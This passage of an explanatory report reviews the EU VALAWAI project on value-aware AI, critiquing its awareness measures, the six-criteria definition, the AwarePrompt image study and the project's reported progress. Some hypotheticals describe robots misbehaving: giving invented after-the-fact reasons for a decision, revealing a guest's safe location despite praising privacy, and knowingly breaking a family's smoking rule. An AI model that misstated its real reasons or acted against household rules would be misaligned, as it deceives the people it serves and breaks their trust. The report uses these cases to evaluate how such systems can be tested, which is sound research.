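The staircase lamp scores 1 bit, the most a single on-off output can score, yet it involves no values. A high CMI alone therefore doesn't show value awareness. Even when the sender detects values, CMI doesn't measure whether the receiver serves them. If the recommender replaced every score *r* with 1 − *r*, Marta would get the posts that suit her least, but the CMI would be the same because each new score still identifies the old one.

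The consortium answers that CMI is one measure among several. The alignment formula measures whether norms promote a value, and experiments with users test whether people perceive the system as value-aware. Prevedello and colleagues also say that they did not examine other aspects of awareness. Using separate measures is reasonable, and a measure of alignment would detect the problem with the reversed recommender if somebody applied it to the system's recommendations.

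So far, the researchers have applied the measures to different things: CMI to the recommender, the alignment formula to simulated societies, ratings of agreement to commercial and open language models, and questions about perception mostly to stories and pictures of robots. No published study applies all of them to one system. The periodic report gives no pass mark for any measure and no rule for combining them. None of the five measures clearly tests whether a system has acquired the right values or gives its true reasons, although the project's definition of value awareness includes both acquisition and explanation.

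*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct test for systems that write text. Its method scores how strongly a model's answers express a target value, and how much a prompt increases that score over a baseline prompt. Tests on a variant of the open model Wizard-Vicuna, using Schwartz's basic values and a set of dialogues, showed that prompts alone can steer answers towards a value. The same comparison could show whether VALAWAI's reflection component changes what the robot says. But an answer can express a value without respecting it. For example, a robot could praise privacy and then tell a guest where the safe is.

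### Six criteria for an aware robot

Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI*, approach the question through a definition. Embodied AI means AI with a body or sensors through which it deals with its surroundings. They insist on naming what a system is aware of, since awareness of everything is out of reach, and call it aware of X if it meets six conditions. Here X is a family's rule against smoking indoors:

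- Access: the robot can retrieve the rule and detect that somebody wants to smoke.
- Attention: it picks this out from the rest of the conversation.
- Integration: it combines the rule, the request and the place into one account of the situation.
- Action: it changes its behaviour or intervenes.
- Coherence: it treats similar requests alike, during a conversation and over time.
- Explainability: it gives the actual reasons for its decision, with data that others can verify.

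CMI relates to access and integration. The Sony team's own definition in the talk has three parts: access to information, coherence of the system's internal representation, and the ability to express that representation.

The condition on explanation is the most demanding for VALAWAI. Abbo and colleagues rule out reasoning after the fact, "which any Large Language Model certainly enables", because it adds nothing to safety or accountability. A robot that sends Tom into the garden and then gives a plausible reason would fail this condition. The toolbox's robot software could pass only if someone showed that its written reflection caused its reply.

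Whether explanation belongs in the definition is debatable. A dog that jumps out of the way of a car is aware of the car but can't explain why it jumped. Abbo and colleagues reply that their definition covers only embodied AI, and that without explanations a system remains inscrutable and hard to trust. That second point is a reason to demand explanations, but it doesn't show that a system that gives none is unaware. Their argument for including action is stronger. A person who can't move is still aware as long as her thoughts can change in response to events, so they count a change inside the system as action.

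None of the six conditions requires the robot to obey the rule. A robot that understood the rule, consistently handed out ashtrays and truthfully explained that it preferred to please guests would qualify as aware. This fits Steels's red light example but not the toolbox documentation's definition of value awareness. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has little empirical support so far and present it as a starting point for discussion.

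### Generated pictures of values

In *AwarePrompt*, Ciupinska, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) wanted to find pictures that make a person suddenly recognise a value, so that they could record the person's brain activity at that moment. They hoped to use such recordings later to assess whether people see an AI system as more of a moral agent when it is value-aware.

The researchers took 162 words from ValueNet, a dataset of dialogues about values, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make three pictures for each. Each prompt was the word and its dictionary definition. Early pictures contained lettering, resembled old engravings or were cluttered, so they added a list of things to avoid: "text, letters, drawing, scan, complex, chaos".

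Thirty-six native Italian speakers took part, 12 for each third of the words. They had up to a minute to look at three pictures and think of the word. After typing an answer, they rated how suddenly it came to them, how confident they were and how much they had to reinterpret what they saw. The program then revealed the word, and they reported whether they had felt an "aha" and how well the pictures represented the word.

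On average, participants found the right word in 15% of trials. More than half of them succeeded for only 17 of the 162 words. When they rated the pictures afterwards, 85 sets scored above 3 out of 5. Ciupinska and colleagues call the match rates promising in their abstract, but concede in their discussion that participants couldn't objectively recognise the values. They suspect that some participants gave synonyms, which counted as wrong, and planned to check.

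The ratings are weak support because participants gave them after seeing the answer. A picture of an old man reading may seem to illustrate wisdom well once participants have seen the word, even if it would have suggested patience or solitude equally well before.

For the brain study, the researchers kept the 76 sets that produced a feeling of insight. Their other criteria, which were high suddenness, confidence and reinterpretation, hardly affected the selection. They counted an average above 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 as high, and the rejected sets also averaged more than 2 on all three. The 76 words include "mercy" and "equality", but also "exercise", "production" and "rich", so a brain signal common to all of them might have little to do with morality.

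The experiment tested an image generator and no VALAWAI component. CORDIS lists no publication that appears to report the brain study.

### What the consortium reported to March 2025

The consortium's latest public report covers work up to about month 30 of the 48-month project. The table compares the report with other public information on each of the five objectives.

| Objective | Reported to March 2025 | What else is public |
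|---|---|---|
| Build the architecture (RGNW) | Model defined, first tools presented, development continuing | Documentation of the three layers |
| Develop a framework for decisions in light of values | Five measures and a common terminology defined | Papers on alignment, CMI and the meaning of values |
| Demonstrate adequacy in three domains | Use cases being set up; first data collection and focus groups begun | Components for each domain and tests of some parts |
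| Reduce harmful side effects of AI | Ethics approval obtained; experiments being set up | Experiments with "misleading" counts, which use no AI |
| Release a toolbox | Design and initial software architecture proposed | Twenty documented components |

The report does not claim to show that the model works adequately in any domain. The planned experiments on side effects would assess the harm that existing AI does. That is a necessary first step, but the objective was to show that value-aware AI reduces the harm, which requires comparing it with existing AI.

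The text probably understates the progress. It describes work "in the first year" and reports that focus groups have begun, although the Ghent group had published its focus group research in 2023. Some passages may have been carried over from the earlier report. The consortium also lists six main results that "we foresee", including some already in print, such as the clustering of Italian accounts by their moral tweets.

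### Deliverables and publications

CORDIS lists 13 public deliverables, the formal outputs that a project must submit to its funder. Most are reports or papers, but four are mainly software: two versions of the toolbox, the moral observatory and a first version of the medical tools. Both toolbox deliverables also include reports on the toolbox's adoption.

The CORDIS descriptions seem to state what each deliverable was meant to be, so they are poor evidence of what it became. CORDIS describes *Quantitative measures for Value-Aware AI* as a scientific paper in a "high profile journal", but the CMI paper appeared in conference proceedings, and no journal article on the publication list appears to present the measures. Another description refers to technical contributions "validated in pilot studies" without naming the studies.

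The list of deliverables had the same 13 entries in May 2026 as in December 2025. The medical tools and the report on user studies with robots appear only as version 1, and the social media plug-in, which the Sony team numbered as a deliverable in its talk, is not listed. The plug-in and second versions of the other two may be among the last outputs still to come.

The publication list includes work in demanding venues, such as the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and the NeurIPS and AAMAS conferences, but it contains less research on value awareness than its length suggests. Some papers appear two or three times, and others concern keyword extraction, text coherence or matching pupils with work placements.

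Peer review also hasn't established that the toolbox works as a whole, because reviewers assessed only a proposed algorithm, a study design or an experiment on a single component. The papers on CMI, the six criteria and AwarePrompt all appeared in a special session at the 2024 ICAART conference. The European Innovation Council counts that session among the joint activities of the "Awareness Inside" projects, so the setting was friendly, though the reviewers may still have been strict.

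### The final phase

On an undated page about the project's impact, still online in July 2026, the council says that VALAWAI's focus is shifting to consolidating the toolbox, "validating value-aware AI in real-world settings" and growing the research community. Validation in real settings was therefore still to come when the page was written, and little time may have remained for it if the project ended in September 2026, as its dates suggest.

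The community has continued to meet. *Value Engineering in AI*, the announcement of the VALE 2026 workshop held on 15–17 August 2026, lists VALAWAI and the Spanish project EVASAI as supporters. The workshop's topics include trust in value-aligned systems and how people perceive them, so some of the testing may continue under other grants.

No final report seems to be public yet. EU projects normally have about two months after they end to submit one, and publication takes longer, so its absence is little evidence of the project's outcome.

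### No independent evaluation so far

Nobody outside the consortium appears to have published an evaluation of VALAWAI's systems. An ethics committee approved the research, and the consortium worked with an ethical adviser, but their task was to check for ethical risks, not to test whether the software works. Expert reviewers may have assessed the project for the EU, but such assessments usually stay confidential.

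Outsiders could start testing without the consortium's cooperation because the components are open source. They could collect the robot's replies with and without its reflection component, then ask judges who don't know which version produced each reply to mark it against a list of household rules.
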